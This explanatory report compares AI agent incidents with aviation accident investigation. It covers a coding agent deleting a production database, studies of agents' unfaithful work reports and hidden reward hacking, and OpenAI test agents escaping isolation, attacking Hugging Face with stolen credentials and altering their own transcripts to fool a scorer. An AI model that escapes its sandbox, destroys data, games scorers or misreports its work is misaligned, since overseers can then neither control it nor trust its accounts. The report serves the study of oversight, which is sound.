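| PocketOS: it had a rule against destructive commands | Cursor's system prompt and the project's rules | He considers the quotation consistent with both |
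| PocketOS: it did not read Railway's documentation | The action log, which he did not publish | Unknown |
| PocketOS: it guessed that only staging would be affected | The request, which names a volume but no environment | Consistent with a guess, but no proof of one |

The rule that the agent quoted forbids destructive git commands, which change a project's version history. It did not literally apply here, because the agent deleted a volume through a hosting company's interface. The agent argued that the deletion was far worse than a destructive git command, which is a fair reading of the rule's intent, but it then confessed to breaking the rule itself. An account can be wrong by admitting too much as well as too little, and a customer who has just lost a database is likely to ask in a way that invites self-blame.

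Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirmed the request and the token, and reported that the company had recovered the database with all the customer's data. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane had believed that his newest recoverable copy was three months old. He had good grounds, since Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere. In both incidents the first report of permanent loss was wrong, though at PocketOS it came from a person.

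The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab listed kinds with narrower access, but conceded that Railway's setup process made it easiest to create a token with more access than the job needed. He also acknowledged that the agent had used an old route that deleted data immediately, whereas customers who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway then added the same delay to that route.

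In *9 seconds*, the Substack writer mhsu2112, who has worked as a financial regulator, presents a trial "Agent Accident Report" on the loss. It is modeled on the NTSB's report on TWA 514, which looked beyond the pilots and controllers. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 helped draft it from public material, including the two companies' posts and technical documentation. The report classes the loss as a failure of control over a live system, which the agent accelerated. Any person or script with the same token could have deleted the volume. The report attributes the loss to conditions that existed before the agent acted: the powerful token, the immediate deletion, backups that failed together with the original, and an independent copy about 90 days old.

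Those findings do not depend on the agent's confession, which is a good reason to prefer them. They do not explain why the agent treated deletion as a repair. To study that, investigators would need the reasoning trace and the exact text the model received, and the drafting models had neither. One of them also came from the company that made the agent's model, a conflict of interest that an official investigator would have to avoid. mhsu2112 describes the findings as provisional.

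### How a model produces an explanation

When a user asks a model why it did something, the software sends it the text of the session so far, including instructions, messages, tool calls and their results. The model generates its answer from that text and has no separate memory of the event. In a long session, the software may have cut or condensed the earlier parts, and a new session may begin with only a summary.

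The model is therefore more like an investigator with a partial transcript than a pilot remembering a flight. It can read which command it ran, but it has to infer why, and its training on human writing makes it likelier to give some reasons than others. People who accidentally wipe a database often say they panicked or guessed, so a similar explanation from a model will sound right whether or not anything comparable happened in it.

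A reasoning trace from before the action is better evidence than a later report, because the model wrote it without knowing the outcome. Often little of the trace remains. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 coding sessions and found reasoning traces in only 670. The typical piece was 40 characters long, which suggests the software had stored summaries of the reasoning.

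Errors in an agent's account of its work can also affect later sessions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent resuming a task in a fresh session depends on records of earlier work. If those records include a false claim that the tests passed, the next agent can end up relying on it.

### What final reports leave out

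The sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied come from SWE-chat, a public collection from developers working on their own projects. About 83% used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They compared the agent's final message with its action log. Each claim in the message could match at most one action, and the omission rate was

1 − (actions that some claim matches ÷ all actions in the log)

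The agents' reports mentioned about one in eleven of their actions. Another model that read only the report identified roughly a fifth of the types of action in the log. Neither figure depended on whether the developer later had to correct the agent.

Much of this omission is harmless. Readers don't need a list of every file the agent opened, just as pilots don't log every movement of the controls. But the measure counts opening a file and erasing a folder equally, and 1,148 of the 355,942 actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands. A fairer test would check whether the missing facts change what the reader does next. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) sets up such a test by comparing the instructions that follow from a report alone with those that follow once the missing facts are restored.

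Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports drift towards what the agent had planned to do. They measured how much of the report's sequence of actions appeared, in the same order, in the plan and in the log, then subtracted the log's share from the plan's. Reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But their resemblance to the plan, relative to the log, grew as the work departed further from the plan, so reports may be least reliable for sessions that went off course.

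The same study suggests that a model may be too lenient when checking these reports. The researchers had a model judge whether the log supported individual claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 66 of these claims, while the human reader accepted only 36. Because of this gap, the researchers drew no conclusion about false claims.

Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and kept 435 reports that they could assess. One researcher compared each report with the records of the work, and another verified the result. In 162 reports, or 37%, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. This standard is broad, so the figure does not mean that 37% of the reports were mostly wrong or that the work behind them was bad. The researchers did not count a claim against a report merely because the agent had run no test.

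Yang and colleagues collected 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected. Just over 69% overstated success. In one session, an agent added code to create missing database tables and said this ensured they would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent discovered only then that its code was discarding every instruction because each one began with a comment. Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time. The collection includes only claims that users caught, so it probably misses subtler errors. Both studies draw on the same coding sessions, and agents that do other work may report differently.

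A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence, because researchers can plant the event and record it independently. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), researchers planted a file with the same name as a software component that a program expected, so the program ran the wrong code. Agents expressed awareness of the risk at some point in 74% of the trials in which the planted code ran, but most trials ended without a final report that mentioned the problem. One agent, running the model GLM-5.3, claimed that the file had never run, but the independent log recorded 19 executions. Some agents also deleted or overwrote the traces the code had left, so the final files would have misled investigators too. The evidence survived in the independent log, which was outside the agent's workspace.

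In *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, Neely (2026) says a chat log is enough for an agent that books meetings, but not for one that spends money or advises customers, because in a dispute the company would have only the agent's version of events.

### What reasoning traces leave out

Since the final report is a poor guide, investigators might turn to the reasoning trace. Researchers test whether a trace includes what influenced an answer by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a suggestion that B is correct. They then take the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether its trace acknowledges the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often did not acknowledge the hint, with rates of acknowledgement as low as 25% for some kinds of hint.

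A model's visible answer can omit far more than its trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the influence of hints in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. The figures were 97.8% and 3% for Step-3.5-Flash, and 97.8% and 5.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on how a person or program judges whether a trace acknowledges the hint. In *Lie to Me*, two automatic methods gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6% for the same material. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a more fundamental objection, that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. Searching for the hint can also mislead in the opposite direction, since a model may mention it in a final check even though the hint played no part in the reasoning.

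*Thought Branches* (2025) describes a way around the problem, which is to rerun the model from different points in its trace and see where the distribution of answers shifts. The hint may cause one plainly illogical step, or it may add a slight bias that builds up through the trace. In the second case, a reader could find every sentence reasonable and still miss the cause, much as a cockpit recording can contain nothing unusual while the crew drifts into a mistake.

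### Rewarding an honest confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking with an incentive similar to the FAA's penalty waiver for pilots. After the model answers a user, a system message asks it for a second output, the confession. In it, the model has to list the instructions its answer should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

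In ordinary training, a single reward combines correctness, helpfulness, safety and users' preferences, so a polished answer that hides a shortcut can score well. OpenAI had a separate reward model score the model's confession for honesty alone, and that score did not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated and admitted it therefore kept its reward for the answer and got an additional reward for the confession. This goes further than the FAA, which doesn't reward pilots for confessing.

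In one example, a model had to write a letter from a chef in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It did not count the words reliably but put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which might have fooled a grader. In its confession, it reported that the counts were wrong.

OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This rate is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. For example, if a model broke instructions in 20% of cases, a 4.4% rate would mean it concealed or overlooked about 22% of its violations.

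The researchers also trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. As training went on, its main answers scored better with the weak judge but worse with a stronger evaluator. An equally weak judge graded its confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model confessed to nearly all of its violations. OpenAI thinks that telling the truth with evidence is generally easier than inventing a consistent story. The method relies on this assumption because it doesn't require anyone to know whether the model really broke the rules.

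Almost all the failures to confess came from confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise that it had made a mistake. The Lion Air captain's omission was this kind of failure, and the Replit agent's wrong answer about the rollback may have been too. Promising reporters safety does not help when they haven't noticed the mistake. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, done with little computing power and data. The confession also covers only the model's last answer, but an agent may work for hours and make its worst mistake in the middle.

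### Penalising the reasoning

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with the opposite incentive. A penalty for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone monitoring only the written reasoning would have seen an improvement while the behaviour got worse.

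Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and open mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant there. The penalty is therefore the likely cause of the drop in mentions. The penalised run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

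Punishment reduced the admissions without reducing the conduct, which resembles the outcome that aviation's protections are meant to prevent. But the cause is different, because a pilot who fears a fine remembers the event and decides to keep quiet, while Google's model need not have feared or decided anything. Training strengthened whatever patterns of text and action had scored well, and solutions scored better when the reasoning didn't admit the conduct.

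### Why protection works differently for a model

Pilots become more willing to speak when a regulator stops fining those who report their mistakes, but their memories and eyesight stay the same. Training on a changed reward, by contrast, alters the model that will write the next report. Developers therefore have more influence over honesty than any aviation authority has, and more ways to damage it by accident. In OpenAI's experiment the two scores were separate, but training on both still adjusted the same model.

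Training rules that have nothing to do with reporting can also make a model's account of its work less accurate. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to exploit their training tasks. When the researchers added a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, the model still cheated, but its reasoning presented the work as a real attempt to solve the problem, even though nobody had punished it for admitting to cheating.

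Ordinary rewards for finished work may have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues warn that AI judges can mistake confident closing language for success, and that training on their scores could reinforce false reports. In one case they cite, a model that simulates an agent's environment learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions and scored higher without becoming more accurate. Some judges are less easily misled, though. In another test they cite, fixed persuasive replies with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

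Developers can check an agent's reports against a record the agent did not write. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the action log. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight, about 13 points better than the same model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The researchers suggest that such checks could also inform training. That would be riskier than using them for review, because a model trained against a detector could learn to write the false claims it misses, as Google's model learned to leave its shortcuts out of its reasoning. OpenAI's weak-judge experiment suggests that this need not happen. Until someone repeats it at a larger scale, developers would be wise to test honesty with at least one detector that they never use in training.

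## The 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit security flaws, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment on a task from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. From 8 July, agents found ways to leave messages for one another on an internal server and then to reach the internet. Some used login credentials that other people had exposed online to enter Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next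 day.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR.

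The three agreed with OpenAI on seven questions on 29 July and planned to spend two days on its premises. OpenAI invited them back for two more days in early August and another two in the middle of the month. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's action log and full reasoning trace, and a copy of the main message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

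OpenAI chose the period that the investigators could study. It ran from 26 June, when OpenAI said an agent first gained administrator rights on the internal server, to 13 July, after the last significant attack on Hugging Face. Almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not study either. The agreement also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

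OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, except for details of the work's scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also cut some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators marked that cut and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

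The investigators could not use the main model, an unreleased research system that ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just led an attack, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the model with one condition changed.

### Why the agents attacked

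Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent proves that it has exploited the flaw by submitting a secret string hidden in the program. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the intended flaw cannot be exploited in 30 to 40% of the programs. Many agents therefore had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to generate the right string for any task.

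The agents assumed in their reasoning that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without this effort.

The agents' commands alone would have looked like an attempt to steal the answers. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that media accounts commonly described the attack that way. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports Cotra's observation that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers. Investigators needed the reasoning traces to discover the mistaken assumption behind this continued coordination,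 much as the NTSB needed the Black Hawk's wrong altitude reading to understand its crew's actions.

Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and wrote that they wanted to help their peers.

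These are stated reasons, and a trace can omit the reason that decided an action. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in some settings, so an agent may have treated requests on the board as instructions and joined in without writing that reason down. To test this, the investigators would have had to study the model's training, which the agreement excluded.

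The team's view of the agents' aims changed late. For the first two visits it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Greenblatt wrote that this fuller set greatly changed the team's understanding (quoted in Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). Transcripts chosen for signs of a break-in may well make the break-in look like the agents' main project, when it had grown out of their efforts to fool the scorer. After an air crash, nobody has to choose which flight data to hand over, because the recorder holds the whole flight.

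To find out how complete the final set of transcripts was, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts came from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. However, most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's work, and some agents had also communicated elsewhere. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the team reconstructed them and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Aligning an aircraft's two recorders is a similar problem. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why.

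### Too much to read

According to *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026), the transcripts contain about as much text as 10,000 novels. At ten hours a novel, three people reading full time would need about 17 years to finish them. By contrast, an NTSB group starts its work on a cockpit voice recording by listening to all of it.

The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts for patterns and picked out passages for people to check. The agents also wrote over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight what mattered most. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". Wijk and colleagues call the agents "often-unreliable" and admit that they had to defer to them substantially.

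Some of the errors went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect that other errors remain. They think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the ones they caught.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look innocent. The first analysis agent did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. A second, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. Albergotti compares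 this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers approved.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident that they would have caught one. An accident crew, by contrast, is not allowed to help transcribe its own recording. Using another developer's model would have avoided the conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its transcripts, and that model might have made similar mistakes. Investigators could also measure an analysis agent's reliability by planting known events in some transcripts and counting how many it reports.

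The three had only six days and could not have covered a record this large without AI. They say they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

### Agents that can change the record

In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had altered small parts of the record of their own actions. The agents' reasoning indicates that they wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people, but the investigators were reading the same transcripts. All the alterations the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out because a skilful alteration might leave no trace.

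A crew cannot normally rewrite a flight data recorder, because nothing in the cockpit lets a pilot change its stored measurements. Pilots can lose a voice recording, as happened after the TWA dive in 1979. Investigators who find a blank tape at least know that something is missing, but an altered transcript can look complete.

An agent works by running commands on computers, and the software that logs those commands may be on the same machines or on connected ones. An agent that is good at finding security flaws may be able to reach the logging software. Developers therefore have to make the log independent of the agent. They can record its actions from a system it cannot access and let data flow only one way, as the draft standard for robots' ethical black boxes requires. A tamper-evident seal added later would not reveal an entry that was false when it was sealed.

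Delay in copying the record can also create doubt. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, when agents already had administrator rights over the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try and fail to edit or delete messages. They think it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the board, but they had no transcripts from the week after 13 July. Hugging Face's report that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July matches the transcripts, which provides a partial check from outside OpenAI.

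The agents seem not to have tampered with their written reasoning, although anyone with the full transcript could read that too. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why. One possible explanation they give is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, so the models may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading it. If so, that policy preserved the best evidence of the agents' motives. Google accidentally penalized its model's reasoning, which suggests how a developer could lose such evidence.

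### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI and the outside investigators published separate reports on 26 August. OpenAI's report drew on the investigators' work, but they did not see it in advance, and their terms did not include checking its claims.

| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 91 pages | 37 pages |
| Period covered | Mainly 7 to 13 July | May to July |
| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked | To find material that would help with their tasks |
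| Instructions to the agents | Summarised | Prompt left out |
| Warnings before the attack | Outside the agreed scope | Described |

The two accounts of motive partly overlap. In a summary of the outside investigation, Greenblatt (2026) lists finding solutions to particular tasks among the agents' other reasons. But OpenAI's account omits the mistaken assumption about the scorer, which explains why agents that could already produce the answers went on to attack another company.

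The most valuable part of OpenAI's report covers the warnings its staff missed. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the internal server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity made the server unavailable, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were not yet aware of the message board or its significance.

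The FAA also failed to act on warnings before the Potomac collision, but the NTSB could question FAA employees and study the agency's records to find out why. The outside investigators in this case could not ask why staff let the June test continue, so the public has only the company's explanation.

OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have led to a faster response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) was disappointed by how little OpenAI reflected on its decisions and safety culture. Forlini noted that Hugging Face's own account, published in July, gave more technical evidence in fewer pages.

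### Who set the terms

Jackson and Ford credited OpenAI with bringing in three outsiders, whom they described as among the most respected people in their field. But they objected that the company under investigation had chosen the investigators and decided what they saw. Arnold and Llerena, two critics quoted by Common Dreams, similarly complained that the only people known to have examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They suggested the NTSB as a better model, one of several proposals made in response to the incident.

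The comparison with a crash inquiry is fair on most of these terms. An airline does not choose the investigators or the dates they may study. Countries that dispute a draft report cannot delete passages from it. Investigators can also examine the airline's management and the regulator, as they did with Lion Air and the FAA.

Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they were aware their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They say this influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and cuts, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also say that OpenAI answered their questions openly and gave them more data when they asked, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent.

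OpenAI extended the investigators' visit from two days to six and gave them a larger set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps in the first set. The published findings are also unflattering to the company. But a reader cannot tell whether the investigators softened any passages to protect future access. Cotra herself wrote that people should not have to rely on companies to invite investigators or share data voluntarily. The NTSB does not face this pressure, because it has a legal right to investigate the next crash whether or not the airline liked its last report.

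Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, told OpenAI that its answers to his questions were insufficient because it had not released the logs. Publishing them in full would be risky, since they contain working attack techniques and stolen credentials. OpenAI could reasonably keep the logs from the public, much as American law keeps cockpit audio from the public, but the risk does not justify limiting what an independent investigator can read.

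## Proposals for AI incident reporting and independent investigation

OpenAI decided who could read the logs of the Hugging Face attack, for how long and for what purpose. After an air accident, the law sets these terms, and NASA's reporting system encourages pilots to report smaller problems before anyone gets hurt. Since 2024, several groups have proposed similar arrangements for AI. The proposals differ mainly in who would receive the reports, how reporters would be protected, and whether anyone could demand the underlying logs.

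### A reporting hub modelled on NASA's

In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked Congress to set up a voluntary national hub for AI incidents. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published the proposal. Companies, researchers and members of the public would report failures, security breaches and newly discovered dangerous capabilities. The hub would probably sit at NIST, the US standards institute, because NIST works closely with industry but does not regulate it. The FAA chose NASA to collect crew reports for a similar reason.

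The form would accept as much detail as a reporter wanted to give but require very little. Reporters could choose to share their names only with the hub's staff, and the law would protect employees from retaliation. Companies that let the hub share redacted versions of their reports might get earlier or fuller access to other contributors' reports. Croxton and colleagues estimate the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year.

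Companies would get less protection than pilots do. The hub's staff could pass incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, both of which bring cases against companies. The proposal recommends steps to limit retribution but no waiver of penalties like the FAA's. Removing names would also protect an AI company less than it protects a pilot, because few companies train the most capable models and a description of the model might identify its developer.

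The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, wants to require companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Reporting near misses and operational failures would stay voluntary. This is closer to aviation, where crews must report an engine failure but can choose whether to tell NASA that they misread a chart.

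### SAFE

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a draft scheme for incidents involving AI agents. Its sponsor, the Open Secure AI Alliance, has more than 120 member organisations. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for public comment on 4 August.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the events that members would agree to report:

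- an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation;
- it breaches confidential information;
- it keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised;
- certain near misses.

The draft says that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". An agent's belief that it was in a simulation may explain an incident, but the company would still have to report it.

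Members would also preserve nine categories of evidence, including prompts, execution traces, tool calls, human approvals, and the agents' identities, permissions and credentials. Evidence like this could have settled some open questions about the PocketOS deletion, such as whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation.

| Deadline | What a SAFE member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organisation |
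| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary findings, where security, legal and investigative limits allow |
| 90 days | Report on repairs |

Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's system, and he compared the harness, the software that runs an agent and has access to everything it does, to a flight recorder. Aviation normally keeps crew reports and flight recorders separate. A pilot who reports to NASA sends a written account without flight data, and the FAA's protection for pilots who report does not cover accidents. SAFE would ask a company both to report a serious incident and to preserve the automatic record of it. Analysts with access to both could check the report against the record, but the company would take a larger risk than the pilot does.

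TinyFish (2026), a company that builds web agents, criticises SAFE because reports would go to the alliance itself, whereas NASA acts as an intermediary between pilots and the FAA. The company also objects that the draft lists the removal of identifying details as a principle but has no working procedure for it. It adds that the draft offers no immunity and states that regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights". TinyFish concludes that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the evidence a company had preserved to help others learn.

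The Linux Foundation says SAFE would operate neutrally, with no vendor controlling its findings. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", and the alliance expects companies to share because security teams already exchange information about threats. But those exchanges mostly concern outside attackers, while a SAFE report might describe harm done by the reporting company's own agent. Cybersecurity Dive points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had just broken out of tests and entered other companies' systems, are not members.

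Nuclear power offers a precedent for an industry-run exchange. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which shares lessons confidentially among plants. However, the US regulator separately requires plants to report serious events, so an operator can't hide one by withholding it from the institute. SAFE has no such regulator behind it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nuclear power, aviation and seven other safety-critical industries. Their framework treats the policy goal and who submits the reports as separate design choices. A scheme meant for learning can promise confidentiality more easily than one meant to hold companies to account.

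### What public databases contain

Researchers who study agent incidents today have to work mostly from public sources. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record must have a source and a quotation that supports it.

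The registry distinguishes real harm from a demonstration that harm was possible. It counts Replit's deletion of a customer's database as harm, and EchoLeak as a demonstration because nobody documented a customer losing data.

| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
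| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

About 38% of the records involve real harm, but this percentage doesn't measure the risk of using an agent. It would fall if security researchers published more demonstrations, even if no agent became safer. NASA's report counts have the same limitation. The registry also depends heavily on a few publishers. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involve harm, but 40% do when the ten largest sources are excluded. Kumar and colleagues disclose, as a conflict of interest, that their employer sells security products for agents.

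The registry is most useful for finding gaps in safety tests. For example, all 1,054 test cases for agents in InjecAgent include an attacker's instruction, but 87 of the registry's 184 harmful events had no attacker.

Most of the missing information is the kind only a company would know. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not establish whether safeguards worked. None of the records establishes what access the agent had to its tools, and few give usable information about its authority or whether its actions could be reversed. Better searching would not fill these gaps. Ezell and colleagues found the same gaps in public incident reports.

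### Who would investigate

Finding the cause of a reported incident usually takes an investigation. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, METR called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in a May report, including some in which agents escaped their test environments or made up results.

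METR wants investigators to find out which models were involved, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. Investigators would then trace the behaviour to its origin, such as particular training runs that rewarded it, and judge whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause.

A full investigation would require much more access than a set of transcripts. Investigators would need to run the models, recreate similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. In some cases they might retrain a model without part of its training data to see whether its behaviour changed. Aviation investigators cannot retrain a pilot without a particular lesson to see whether that lesson caused a crash. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The Hugging Face team had six days and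 far less access.

According to *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. OpenAI also supports a provision for mandatory independent verification in the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case were hampered by the difficulty of knowing which files existed. Employee-level access could remove much of that difficulty, but a company can withdraw its promise to provide it.

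Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, want a federal body with legal powers like the NTSB's to investigate AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their plan. The body could compel documents and testimony, employ people able to examine the systems, and bring in outside experts such as METR. To limit the burden on developers, only defined events would trigger an investigation, and each investigation could cover only the incident itself. The law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a company didn't face several investigations at once.

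Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list inquiries that OpenAI already faces from a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. California's attorney general has served a subpoena. Some of these authorities can demand evidence, but they mostly look for violations of the law, so engineers may be as wary of them as pilots are of prosecutors.

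Nguyen and colleagues also warn that an inquiry into how the models behaved can support the company's defence, because blaming the breach on "rogue" agents draws attention away from the managers who designed the test and kept it running. This is a fair criticism of an investigation that examines only the agents' motives. An AI investigator would need the company's internal messages and the decisions of its on-call staff as well as the agents' logs, just as the NTSB looked into the FAA after the Potomac collision.

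States could act before Congress does. Fox-Sowell's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework from the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation, that would give states clear procedures for handling dangerous or unwanted results from AI.

### What the law requires now

Existing laws require some reports, but they seldom give an investigator the logs.

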